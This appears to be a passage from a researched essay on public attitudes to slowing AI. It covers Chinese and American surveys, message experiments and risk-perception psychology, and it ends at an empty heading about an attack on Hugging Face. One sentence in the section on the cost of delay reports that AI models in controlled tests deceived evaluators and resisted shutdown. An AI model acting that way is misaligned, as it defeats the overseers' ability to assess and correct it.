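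Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, attributes the lack of resistance to "control, not consent". Censors have removed articles critical of AI policy, and authorities suspended the social media account of a law professor who criticised surveillance. China has no independent unions or campaign groups that might organise opposition. Such controls affect what people hear about AI and what they feel safe telling an interviewer. But they are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Wang notes that complaints about job losses and scams do circulate, and people in many other developing countries, some with much freer media, are also optimistic about AI.

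Chinese optimism about AI coexists with strong support for regulation, but support for a pause is weaker. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking, China's two leading universities. 80% agreed that AI would do more good than harm, and 85% wanted the government to regulate it, but only 35% supported a worldwide pause of at least six months, while 43% opposed it. A year earlier, Rethink Priorities had found that about twice as many American adults supported a pause as opposed one. In a survey by the Center for Long-Term AI in Beijing, 91% wanted a mandatory ethics, safety and governance framework for large AI models used in social services, but only 27% supported a pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4.

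These results suggest that optimism about AI reduces support for a pause much more than it reduces support for rules. But students at elite universities are a poor match for American adults. The Chinese government also favours regulation, and the students had to provide their WeChat IDs to be paid, which may have discouraged them from disagreeing with official policy.

A larger Chinese survey shows that people can accept AI while recognising its risks. *Beyond Risk Reduction* (2026) draws on in-home interviews with 10,294 adults, who rated the acceptability of 11 uses of AI, from household robots to virtual companions. Acceptance had a correlation of 0.49 with perceived benefits and a weak positive correlation of 0.11 with perceived risks, so people who saw more risk were slightly more accepting. The main analysis excludes respondents who answered "do not know" to key questions, more than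 a third of the sample. The survey also measured willingness to accept products, and people who welcome a household robot may still want companies to take longer over the next generation of AI.

### Users, sex and income

In the United States, heavy users of AI are much less likely than non-users to expect it to harm the country, but only slightly less likely to want it restricted. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of June and July 2026, 29% of heavy users expected AI to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 54% of people who had not used it in the past month. In the same survey, 63% of heavy users and 71% of non-users said the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 60% of heavy users and 64% of non-users opposed new data centers nearby.

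Opinion of AI soured as its use spread, which is not what we would expect if using AI made people favour it. The share of voters who told Fox they never used AI fell from 38% to 27% between June and December 2025. In Napolitan's surveys, 48% of voters called programs like ChatGPT good for America and 28% called them bad in July 2025, but by March 2026 the two groups were equal at 39%. Opinion had also been evenly divided in 2023, so it may have been unusually favourable in the summer of 2025. The change was sharper among young adults. Most of the rise in hostility that Gallup (2026) recorded among them came between 2025 and 2026, even as they took up the technology.

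This is likely because enthusiasts took up AI first. Later users include people who need it for work or school, and using it may not remove their doubts. People can also benefit from AI themselves and still think it harms society. In January, 45% of voters under 30 told Fox News that AI had helped them, while 28% said it had harmed them. A student who relies on a chatbot for essays may still worry that AI will leave fewer jobs after graduation. Use may also have stopped growing. The share of Annenberg's respondents who used AI almost every day fell from 22% in early spring to 16% in summer.

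Men and richer people are more favourable to AI, but even they are hardly enthusiastic. In an NBC News poll of March 2026, favourable views led unfavourable ones by just 2 points among men over 50 and among upper-class voters, the two most positive groups (The Greek Courier, 2026, reposting NBC's report). Among women aged 18 to 49, unfavourable views led by 41 points. In the whole sample, 34% thought AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks and 57% thought the opposite (The Washington Times, 2026).

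In Fox's December poll, 49% of voters earning $50,000 or more thought AI would increase income inequality, compared with 37% of those earning less. Higher earners may be more confident that they will be among those who gain. Men were also more likely than women to favour rapid development in that poll, as the benefit explanation predicts, but majorities of both sexes chose the careful approach.

### Experiments that stress AI's benefits

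Comparing AI users with non-users cannot show that seeing benefits changes what people want, because the two groups differ in many other ways. Experiments can show this by randomly assigning people to read different messages.

In an experiment in May 2024, about 830 Americans read a mock news article on AI's benefits for jobs, health care, safety and education, about 880 read one on its risks in the same areas, and a control group of 1,330 read only a definition of AI. On a seven-point scale, the article on benefits raised support for developing AI by 0.24 points, while the article on risks lowered it by 0.67. The published results give identical figures for a separate question about whether benefits outweigh risks, so one pair may be a misprint. The article on benefits did not reduce support for federal regulation, but the article on risks increased it by 0.21 points. The researchers removed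 anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. They could not screen the control group this way, so the remaining article readers may have been more patient than the control group.

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested how 2,142 Americans responded to a narrower benefit. Some read that AI saves energy in buildings, others read that it consumes huge amounts of electricity, and a control group read neither. The researchers measured beliefs and policy views on scales from −100 to 100. Reading about energy savings raised belief that AI would help the environment by 20.5 points, but lowered support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by only 4.2. Reading about electricity use lowered that belief by 29.4 points and raised support for regulation by 5.4.

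According to the abstract, positive messages lowered support for regulation, but the result is not statistically significant by the usual standard. If the message had no effect, chance alone would produce a fall at least this large about 7% of the time (one-sided p = 0.069), and researchers normally require less than 5%. The negative message's effect met that standard (p = 0.027), though it would narrowly fail a two-sided test, which allows for effects in either direction. Even if the 4.2-point drop is real, it would reduce average support from about 42 to 37, still well on the side of regulation.

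The positive message had a much larger effect on support for something people could gain, subsidies for AI-enabled heating and cooling equipment, which it raised by 15.4 points. It also made people more willing to pay for a chatbot, although the message was about buildings. They may have been judging AI as a whole from one general feeling, which psychologists call the affect heuristic. In both experiments, good news about AI made people keener on the technology without clearly making them less willing to regulate it. Neither experiment asked about a pause, where good news might matter more.

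### The cost of delay

People who resist a slowdown may be weighing real losses sensibly. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) summarises its opponents' case that premature rules would forfeit AI's gains and give ground to China. The case is strongest for medicine. If a slowdown delays an AI-enabled cure from 2035 to 2036, patients who die in between never benefit from it. Lost economic growth also compounds, because each year's growth builds on the previous year's output. These losses are fairly predictable if AI continues to improve, while the added safety depends on whether anyone uses the extra time well.

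Advocates of a slowdown reply that AI models in controlled tests have already pursued goals their operators did not set, deceived evaluators and resisted shutdown. According to the institute's report, abilities that speed up drug discovery also make biological attacks easier. Failures that are tolerable in a chatbot would be far more serious in a system that runs a power grid or develops its own successors. Human extinction would also be irreversible, unlike a delay in AI's benefits.

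The disagreement depends on how much a slowdown would reduce the risk that AI kills everyone, compared with the lives lost to the delay. As a rough example, if advanced AI would prevent 100,000 American deaths a year, a one-year delay would mean losing about 0.03% of a population of 340 million. Counting only lives, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by more than 0.03 percentage points, or about 1 in 3,400. Even if AI could prevent all of the roughly 3 million American deaths each year, the threshold would be just under 1 percentage point.

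By this reasoning, the size of the benefits matters less than whether a slowdown would reduce the risk at all. Someone who expects it to cut the chance of extinction by several percentage points should support it, even if it means giving up a lot. But if rivals would carry on or companies would waste the time, a slowdown would change nothing, and people who expect that should oppose it even if AI is dangerous. Ordinary people have no good way to check which expectation is right.

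Hopes for medicine do not seem to be a major source of resistance to slowing AI. Annenberg asked about 13 areas, seven in the spring and six in the summer, and medical research was the only one in which more Americans expected AI to do good than harm. In the spring, 63% of people aged 65 and over expected AI to help medical research, compared with 43% of the under-30s. Older people also have less time to wait for cures, yet older voters were the most likely to put protection before innovation in Fox's May poll, and baby boomers were the generation most in favour of slow development in the Axios Harris poll. The answers might differ if a question mentioned a delayed cure.

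Perceived benefits therefore explain part of the resistance, mainly to pauses and bans. They help explain why Chinese students support a pause less than Americans do, and why American voters choose safety standards over a ban when offered both. They do much less to explain why large majorities for caution have had so little effect in the United States. In Annenberg's summer survey, 68% of adults said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Even if using AI caused the whole difference between heavy users and everyone else, making every American a heavy user would lower that figure only to 63%.

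## Psychological research on benefits, dread and trust

Ordinary people cannot check most warnings about AI, just as they could not check warnings about nuclear reactors or pesticides. Since the late 1960s, researchers have studied how people decide which technological dangers to accept. Their findings suggest opposite predictions for AI, because people tend to demand strict control of technologies that seem uncontrollable and potentially catastrophic but stay calm about those they enjoy using and have never been hurt by.

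### Chosen and imposed risks

In *Social benefit versus technological risk* (1969), the American engineer Chauncey Starr looked for patterns in accident statistics. He assumed that society had reached an acceptable balance between benefit and danger by trial, error and correction. If so, the death rate from an established technology shows how much danger people will accept for its benefits. Starr measured danger as deaths per hour of exposure and benefit in dollars per person, then compared activities people choose, such as skiing, with those they can hardly avoid, such as living with electric power.

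Starr concluded that people accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times as great as involuntary ones, and that the risk they accept rises with roughly the cube of the benefit. Doubling the benefit would therefore make about eight times the risk acceptable.

These numbers are much less certain than the general idea. Otway and Cohen (1975) refitted Starr's data in *Revealed Preferences* and found that risk rose with the 1.8th power of benefit for voluntary activities and about the sixth power for involuntary ones, instead of with the cube. The involuntary curve had only four points, and Starr had placed one of them, natural hazards, arbitrarily because it had no benefit. Otway and Cohen dropped that point, which left three. Their two curves also crossed, so the ratio between voluntary and involuntary risk depended on the level of benefit, and they called any fixed ratio speculative. They still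 agreed that people's control over a risk and their ability to avoid it matter a great deal.

In Starr's terms, AI poses both voluntary and involuntary risks. People who use a chatbot choose to do so and can stop. But hardly anyone has a say in whether a company trains a superintelligence, and nobody could opt out of the consequences. Starr's finding therefore predicts that people will happily use AI while objecting to the risks that AI companies impose on them. The Annenberg survey fits this prediction, since heavy users had a much better opinion of AI than non-users but were nearly as likely to want more regulation.

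Starr's method cannot show how much risk of extinction people would accept, because it relies on society correcting its mistakes after accidents, and nobody would be left to do that after an extinction.

### Dread and the unknown

Accident records show what people have put up with, which may differ from what they find acceptable. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues (1978) therefore asked people directly. Their 76 participants came from the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, and judged 30 activities and technologies. Some rated each item's benefit to society, while others rated its risk of death. Participants gave their lowest-rated item a 10, and an item that seemed twice as beneficial or risky a 20. All of them then said how much safer each item would have to become, if at all, to be acceptable, and rated it on nine scales describing the kind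 of risk.

Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013. Their average ratings show how differently people see dangers that all kill:

| Scale, from 1 to 7 | Nuclear power | Smoking | Motor vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary to involuntary | 5.1 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Immediate to delayed | 4.4 | 5.5 | 2.2 |
| Known to unknown, for those exposed | 3.6 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
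| Known to unknown, for science | 2.5 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| Uncontrollable to controllable | 2.2 | 5.0 | 4.4 |
| New to old | 3.7 | 5.8 | 5.7 |
| Kills one at a time to kills many at once | 6.0 | 2.4 | 4.1 |
| People are calm about it to people dread it | 5.3 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| Certain not to be fatal to certain to be fatal | 5.7 | 5.1 | 4.7 |

Many of these ratings rise and fall together. For example, people tended to dread items that could kill many people at once (a correlation of 0.68). Both research teams used factor analysis, which finds a few underlying scores that can approximately reproduce a larger set of related ratings. Two scores accounted for 80% of the variation in 1978 and 84% in 2013.

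One of the two dimensions is "unknown risk", which is high for new, poorly understood dangers with delayed effects. The other is "dread risk", which is high for dangers that people fear at a gut level and that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic and likely to kill. These labels come from later work and fit the 1978 data loosely, because the rating for dread in that study was about equally related to both dimensions.

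In 1978, nuclear power was an outlier on both the dread and unknown dimensions. In 2013, people still dreaded it more than any other item, but it had fallen to tenth of the 30 items on the unknown dimension.

*Perception of Risk* (Slovic, 1987), a review of this research, reported that the more people dreaded a hazard, the more they wanted its risks reduced and strictly regulated. A superintelligence that escaped human control would be new, imposed on people, uncontrollable and deadly to everyone at once. On this theory, people should want it regulated at least as strictly as nuclear power. The theory makes no such prediction for a chatbot that helps with homework, and a survey question about "AI" may bring either to mind.

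The 2013 results support the two dimensions better than they support the link between fear and regulation. In 1978, the riskier an item seemed to participants, the more they wanted it made safer, with correlations of 0.66 and 0.75 in the two groups. In 2013 the correlations were only 0.19 and 0.25, too weak to distinguish from zero. Participants rated handguns the riskiest of the 30 items, yet on average found that level of risk roughly acceptable. People can evidently think something is very dangerous without wanting much done about it. However, some averages from this small sample look odd, such as those who had rated risks wanting skiing to be 12 times safer.

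Being poorly understood did not make a technology seem more dangerous either. In the 2013 study, higher dread scores went with higher perceived risk, but higher scores on the unknown dimension went with lower perceived risk. When Fox-Glassman and Weber separated the scales, newer dangers seemed riskier, while dangers that the people exposed did not understand seemed less risky. These estimates are fragile because the nine scales overlap and there were only 30 items. If the pattern holds for AI, a superintelligence might seem less threatening because people find it hard to understand how it could kill them.

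### How liking a technology affects its perceived risk

Society usually bans or abandons technologies that are dangerous and useless, so among those that remain, the riskier ones should tend to be more beneficial. Yet people often judge a technology they find beneficial to be less risky. Alhakami and Slovic (1994), in *A psychological study of the inverse relationship*, linked this to people's overall opinion of a technology. Those who liked a technology tended to rate its benefits high and its risks low, and those who disliked it did the opposite, a pattern known as the affect heuristic.

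The same pattern could arise from careful reasoning. Someone asked how risky cars are might subtract their benefits and report the net danger. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, tested this by making people hurry. Hurrying should weaken the pattern if it comes from calculation and strengthen it if it comes from a quick feeling.

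The participants, 54 psychology students in Australia, rated the risks and benefits of 23 items. About half of them had 5.2 seconds for each rating, and the rest had no time limit. For each item, the researchers calculated the correlation between risk and benefit ratings across participants. It averaged −0.37 among the students with a time limit and −0.12 among the others. For nuclear power plants, the figures were −0.30 and −0.07.

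The result favours the affect heuristic, because random answers from hurried students would have moved the correlation towards zero. But the evidence is weaker than these averages suggest. When the researchers instead calculated a correlation for each student, the averages were −0.45 with time pressure and −0.33 without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The time limit also sped students up only slightly, from about 5.5 seconds per risk rating to 4.4.

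In their second experiment, Finucane and colleagues had participants read about nuclear power, natural gas or food preservatives (Slovic, 2009, *Affect, Reason, and Decision Making*). Each text described either the technology's risks or its benefits as high or low. Reading only that a technology had large benefits led people to judge it less risky, and reading only that it was very risky led them to judge it less beneficial.

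Efendić and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the experiment in two larger studies and again found a strong negative relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit. However, telling people that a technology had few benefits did not make them think it was riskier.

Among the League of Women Voters participants, by contrast, Fischhoff and colleagues found "little systematic relationship" between risk and benefit, and there was none in the 2013 study. Both studies had separate groups rate risk and benefit, so one person's feelings could not affect both ratings, although feelings shared by the two groups could have. The 2013 results also did not support Starr's view that people accept more risk from more beneficial technologies. The correlation between benefit and acceptable risk was 0.31 and 0.42 in the two groups in 1978, but in 2013 it was slightly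 negative in both and indistinguishable from zero.

For AI, the affect heuristic predicts that a useful new product will make the technology seem safer, even if the product provides no evidence of safety. Each release of a better chatbot would therefore make campaigners' work harder. Conversely, a frightening incident might make AI seem less useful, so people might think they would lose less from a slowdown.

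### Trust in companies and in those who warn about them

People who cannot judge a danger themselves have to decide whom to believe. In *Perception of Hazards*, Siegrist and Cvetkovich (2000) asked 91 people to rate the risks and benefits of 25 technologies and activities, how much they knew about each and how much they trusted the authorities managing it. When participants knew little about a technology or activity, those who trusted the authorities saw much less risk and more benefit, but trust made no significant difference when they knew a lot. The negative relationship between perceived risk and benefit also weakened once the researchers accounted for trust, so some of what looks like the affect heuristic may come from people believing or disbelieving the same authorities about both.

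Few people know enough to judge how a frontier model might escape control, so their judgments should depend heavily on whom they trust. People who distrust AI companies should see more danger in their products. But some of the best-known warnings come from people who run or work for those companies. Someone who distrusts the companies may dismiss these warnings as marketing or as an attempt to get rules that keep out competitors. Distrust can therefore increase support for regulating AI while reducing belief that AI could cause human extinction.

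Trust also seems easier to lose than to gain. Slovic (1993), in *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy*, asked 103 students how 45 imaginary news events would affect their trust in the managers of a nearby nuclear plant. Bad news generally reduced trust much more than good news increased it. The main exception was news of a board of local citizens and environmentalists with the legal power to shut the plant down. This suggests that an AI company might gain more trust by giving outsiders the power to stop a training run than by publishing reassuring test results.

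People's existing opinions affect how they respond to good and bad news about a technology. *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs* (Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2004) surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. People who clearly favoured or opposed it tended to interpret events in line with their views. Bad news had a greater effect than good news mainly among those in the middle.

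Incidents such as the Hugging Face attack should therefore damage AI companies' reputations most among people who have not made up their minds. Campaigners who predict a disaster by a certain date may also lose more trust if it doesn't happen than they would gain from several correct predictions.

### Learning about danger from experience or description

Weber (2006), in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, asked why climate change frightened so few people. She argued that worry leads people to take precautions, and that personal experience causes worry much more readily than statistics about a distant future do. People can accept a scientific report as true without being alarmed enough to act. On this view, existential risk from AI should cause even less worry, since nobody has experienced anything like it.

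Experience can also make people underestimate danger. Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev (2004), in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, asked people to choose between gambles after either reading the exact odds or sampling the outcomes. People who read the odds chose as if rare outcomes were more likely than they were, while people who sampled chose as if they were less likely, partly because many had never seen one. Someone who has used a chatbot hundreds of times without serious harm is in a similar position to a person who sampled a gamble and saw only its common outcomes.

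The two studies' findings appear to conflict. Descriptions led people to give rare outcomes too much weight in the gambles, but descriptions of climate change leave people unmoved. The gambles, though, came with exact odds and required an immediate choice. Warnings about AI describe a vague danger at an unknown time, and experts disagree widely about the odds.

Weber also discussed the idea that people have a "finite pool of worry", so that more concern about one danger leaves less for others. This could help explain why people who support slowing AI still rank it below more familiar problems. But Evensen and colleagues later tested the idea in *Effect of "Finite Pool of Worry" and COVID-19 on UK Climate Change Perceptions* (2021) and found little sign that the pandemic had reduced concern about climate change in Britain.

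### Which prediction fits AI

The evidence on AI supports both predictions, but for different kinds of behaviour. Large majorities want AI regulated, developed carefully and kept under human control, as the dread research predicts. But many of the same people have ranked AI below problems they meet in daily life, which fits Weber's argument. Telling a pollster that AI needs strict control requires no strong feeling, whereas joining a campaign or changing a vote usually does.

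People are also more likely to fear AI dangers that resemble ones they already know. In the October ABC News poll, more than twice as many people saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems as saw a high risk of human extinction. Many Americans have received a letter about stolen data, while human extinction has never happened. But people may also have good reason to think hacking is more likely, so the gap alone does not show that experience determines what they fear.

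A German study measured more directly how people weigh AI's risks against its benefits. Brauner and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, asked 1,100 people to rate 71 statements about what AI might do in future. Participants judged how likely, risky and beneficial each development would be, and how positively or negatively they viewed it overall. They saw many of the developments as likely but risky and of limited benefit. Across the statements, perceived benefit was more strongly related to the overall view than perceived risk was, with standardised weights of 0.71 and −0.50.

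These weights suggest that the promise of benefits affects how people see AI, consistent with the second prediction. How likely people thought a development was had no significant relation to their overall view. People can reasonably think an outcome terrible without expecting it, but this result suggests that persuading them that superintelligence is coming soon may do little to change whether they welcome it.

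The Chinese survey of 10,294 adults fits the affect heuristic less well, because people who saw more risk in AI were slightly more willing to accept it. People may notice the risks of products they are interested in, or worry about a product and still want it. American experiments also supported the heuristic only in part, because messages about AI's benefits made people keener on the technology but did not clearly reduce their support for regulation.

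Dread and perceived benefit may also have different effects because people associate them with different kinds of AI. A person can like the AI that exists and dread the AI that companies are trying to build. Campaigners who attack AI in general ask people to give up something they like. A demand limited to superintelligence avoids this problem, but people have the least experience of that danger.

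### When it makes sense to discount a warning

Giving little weight to an uncertain warning can be good reasoning, although psychologists often describe people's reactions to unfamiliar dangers as biases. Suppose someone thinks a danger has a 2% chance of being real. Suppose also that experts would warn about it 90% of the time if it were real and 30% of the time if it were not, because they can be wrong or gain from the attention. The chance that the danger is real and experts warn about it is 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018, and the chance that it is not real and they warn anyway is 0.98 × 0.3 = 0.294. After hearing a warning, this person should put the chance of real danger at 0.018/(0.018 + 0.294), or about 6%.

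If the experts gave false warnings only 3% of the time, the same calculation would give about 38%. All these figures are invented, but they show why two people can reasonably draw very different conclusions from the same warning. Each has to judge how often such experts raise false alarms, which is hard for a danger with no track record.

Reasoning from years without a disaster is less sound. Someone might think it equally likely that AI poses no risk of catastrophe and that it poses a 2% risk each year. Even if the risk is real, the chance of four years without a catastrophe is 92%, so four such years should lower the person's estimate that the risk is real only from 50% to 48%. A catastrophe would raise it to 100%. Bad news can therefore deserve much more weight than good news, and the students in Slovic's study may have been reasoning well when they reacted more strongly to bad news.

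Some scholars worry more about overreaction. *Risk within reason* argues that society gives too much weight to vivid but unlikely dangers and to risks from frontier technologies whose size is hard to estimate, while doing too little about voluntary risks such as driving and poor diet. On this view, strong public demand to control AI could reflect the same mistake, and money spent on controlling AI might save more lives elsewhere. But people can reasonably demand more protection from a danger they did not choose and could not reverse, even if its expected death toll is no higher than that of car accidents. Society can wait for accident figures before deciding how strictly to regulate cars, but not when a technology's first serious accident might kill everyone.

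## Message experiments: responding to warnings that cannot be checked

People who cannot check a warning about AI themselves could follow the experts, but the experts disagree. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, so some researchers must have given far higher estimates than others. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that they fall into two camps.

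Some of the people who warn about AI also run companies that sell it. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. People who distrust the companies may dismiss such a statement as marketing. In the five-country survey that Trippenbach and colleagues draw on, 42% of respondents thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% thought they did.

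### Why people reject the warning

When Rethink Priorities asked Americans about the Center for AI Safety's statement, 59% agreed with it and 26% disagreed. In a second survey, Rethink Priorities also asked people to explain their answers, and about 31% disagreed. The researchers sorted the explanations of those who disagreed, some of whom gave more than one reason.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
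|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 22% |
| People will keep AI under control | 9% |
| AI has benefits | 9% |
| AI is not capable of causing harm | 5% |
| The fear is science fiction | 3% |

The statement's wording probably made people more likely to give the most common reason for rejecting it, that other problems come first, because it prompts a comparison of AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Someone who thinks nuclear war is more urgent can reject the statement and still want AI slowed. But many people named problems the statement doesn't mention, particularly climate change. People younger than the median age put other problems first more often (43%) than older people (28%).

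Few people mentioned AI's benefits, which is evidence against the idea that they reject the warning because they value those benefits. The affect heuristic could still be influencing them, because someone who likes AI and therefore assumes it is under control would give that as their reason for rejecting the warning.

### Which warnings people choose

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which of 18 warnings would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They had written three warnings on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

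The experiment used maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff, in which a respondent sees four randomly drawn messages and picks the most and the least compelling. This forces people to choose, whereas on a rating scale they can call every message very persuasive. Each person answered 15 of these questions and saw each message three or four times on average. Across the whole sample, each message appeared about 3,500 times. A simple way to score a message is to subtract its "least compelling" votes from its "most compelling" votes and divide by the number of times it appeared. A message with 1,200 "most" votes and 500 "least" votes would score (1,200 − 500)/3,500 = 0.2.

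Jobs was the top-ranked theme and children also scored highly, while existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups but did slightly better among people aged 18 to 24, who placed it fourth. The three messages about children were the most consistent. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well overall and best among Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

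MaxDiff scores are relative, so they do not show how many people any message would move. Each question has one winner and one loser, so some theme has to score badly even if all six would get people to protest. If everyone found the jobs messages only slightly more compelling than the extinction messages, the jobs messages would still win every direct comparison.

With three messages per theme, one weak message can also lower the theme's average. Mental health scored poorly largely because people disliked a message about a chatbot acting as a therapist. Without that message, the theme's average was about zero.

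The test also measured what people thought they would do. In Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the threat to their own job with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A message about jobs can therefore do best in the test and still not lead people to protest.

Trippenbach and colleagues are campaigners as well as researchers, but they think the danger of extinction is real, so they had no obvious reason to want messages about it to fail. However, they wrote all the messages, and other people might have written better ones about extinction.

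### How far a warning changes minds

A message that does worse than others in a comparison can still change what people think. In 2024, Hoes and Gilardi ran three experiments for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), with 10,800 participants, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest American. Some participants saw five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others saw headlines about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group saw none. In two of the experiments, participants rated AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe on a five-point scale, and the headlines about existential risk raised these ratings by 0.28 and 0.25 points. One of these experiments also used a ten-point scale, on which the effect was not statistically significant after correcting for the many hypotheses tested.

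Longer texts can also shift opinion. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 Americans excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other large-scale harms from AI. Afterwards, the readers viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and were less confident that testing could make AI safe. It was unclear whether they had become more worried about losing control of AI. The questions about testing and control differed before and after the reading, which could explain part of any change in those answers.

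The loss of confidence in testing is awkward for campaigners who want stricter tests before release, because a frightening article may persuade readers both that AI is dangerous and that stricter tests will not work. Wording seems to matter less than content. Hou and colleagues' other 718 participants read neutral texts about AI, and describing AI in human terms, such as thinking and making decisions, made little or no difference.

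*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, by the research group AI Impacts, reports a more informal test. The group asked about 570 Americans for the probability that very advanced AI would make humanity extinct or take away most of its power, then showed each person one argument and asked again. In the main round, with 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. If people were equally likely to move in either direction, a gap that large would appear by chance about 6% of the time. The average estimate rose by 1.3 percentage points.

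An earlier round, with 40 people, also listed counterarguments under each argument. In that round, 21 people lowered their estimates and only 7 raised them. Opponents will supply counterarguments in any real debate, so experiments that present only one side probably exaggerate the effect of a warning.

AI Impacts also included a dummy argument, which was only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. People found it more compelling than most of the real arguments, although it barely raised their estimates. Evidently many people who call an argument compelling are not judging how well it supports the conclusion. This is a reason to be careful with MaxDiff, which relies on similar judgements.

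The largest changes came from a live event. In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard University about the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments. Of about 180 people in the audience, 89 completed matching surveys before and after. Their median estimate rose from 50% to 70% for the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies proceeded largely unimpeded.

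That jump looks bigger than it was, because people chose from seven wide ranges and the median moved up by one. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times. Newcomers' estimates moved most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before, 9 raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the 10 self-described experts, none raised their estimates and 2 lowered them.

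AI Impacts' respondents became less worried after encountering counterarguments, but most of the Harvard audience did not. Soares could answer each objection at Harvard, whereas AI Impacts presented written counterarguments without a reply. But the Harvard audience had chosen to attend a talk about extinction and was already far more worried than AI researchers in general. People may also have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who co-wrote the study, and nobody checked whether their new estimates lasted. The event shows how a long discussion can affect willing listeners, but a mass campaign would first have to find them.

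### Why warnings of extinction do badly

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death. They rely on terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people defend their self-esteem and their existing view of the world. On this account, telling people that everyone will die leads them to dismiss the message. The researchers admit having no direct evidence of this for AI.

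Many Labs 4, a replication project, has also cast doubt on the theory itself. More than a dozen laboratories repeated a classic experiment in which Americans who had thought about their own death more strongly preferred a writer who praised the United States to one who criticised it. The laboratories could not reproduce the effect, with or without advice from the original researchers, though defenders of the theory dispute the analysis. The failed replication weakens the explanation but does not refute it, because the experiment tested loyalty to a worldview, not whether people shun warnings.

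Hoes and Gilardi's experiments provide more direct evidence. Headlines about existential risk made participants see the danger as greater. If reminders of death made people reject the message, the headlines should have had no effect or the opposite one. People might still avoid such headlines when they aren't paid to read them.

Another suggestion is that people underestimate exponential growth, and so do not see how quickly AI could become dangerous. If an AI ability doubles every four months, it will be 8 times as great after one year and 64 times as great after two. Someone who adds the first year's gain again would expect it to be only 15 times as great by then. The 22% of dissenters who told Rethink Priorities that AI was not a threat yet may have made this mistake. But underestimating growth cannot easily explain why extinction came last in the message test, because predictions of mass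 job losses also depend on rapid improvement, and jobs came first.

The explanation that best fits the rankings is that people engage with dangers they can relate to their own lives, much as Weber argued about climate change. Most adults have a job or a child, or know somebody who does. Trippenbach and colleagues similarly argue that the 1983 television film *The Day After* could make nuclear war vivid because many viewers remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. *The As-If Machine* (2026) reports that personalised stories people wrote with an AI system made distant policy risks feel closer. Campaigners may therefore be able to create a personal connection where people's experience does not provide one.

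Personal experience does not explain everything, though, since weapons of mass destruction scored better than inequality and mental health, which far more people know at first hand. A simpler explanation is that people consider extinction unlikely. Hoes and Gilardi's participants rated existential risks as less likely than immediate harms, but about as serious if they happened. Someone who thinks this way has a good reason to care more about jobs than about extinction, even without any bias about death or growth.

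### From agreement to action

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, measured what people did as well as what they said. In late 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about AI and automation from a fictitious politician, and a control group read none. Participants could then choose one of three real petitions on Change.org and follow a link to sign it.

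The pessimistic statement, which predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, raised the share of people who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, from 64% in the control group. But political statements about AI reduced mobilisation overall. People who read the optimistic or balanced statement were about 3 points less willing to sign a petition, and there was no sign that the pessimistic statement brought in many new signatories.

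Almost 43% of the participants said they intended to sign a petition, but only about 3% did, so it is risky to judge a message by what people say they will do. Those who didn't sign may still have had real opinions, since following a link takes some effort and people may not want their names on a public petition.

The ranking of themes could even reverse if it counted the people who act rather than those who promise to. Suppose 40% of people promise to act after a message about jobs and 1 in 20 of them does, so 2% of the audience acts. If only 20% promise to act after a message about extinction but 1 in 5 of them does, 4% of the audience acts. These numbers are invented, and no experiment has shown that people who fear extinction keep their promises more often. But a movement needs people who will act, and MaxDiff cannot identify which message produces the most of them.

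### The attack on Hugging Face

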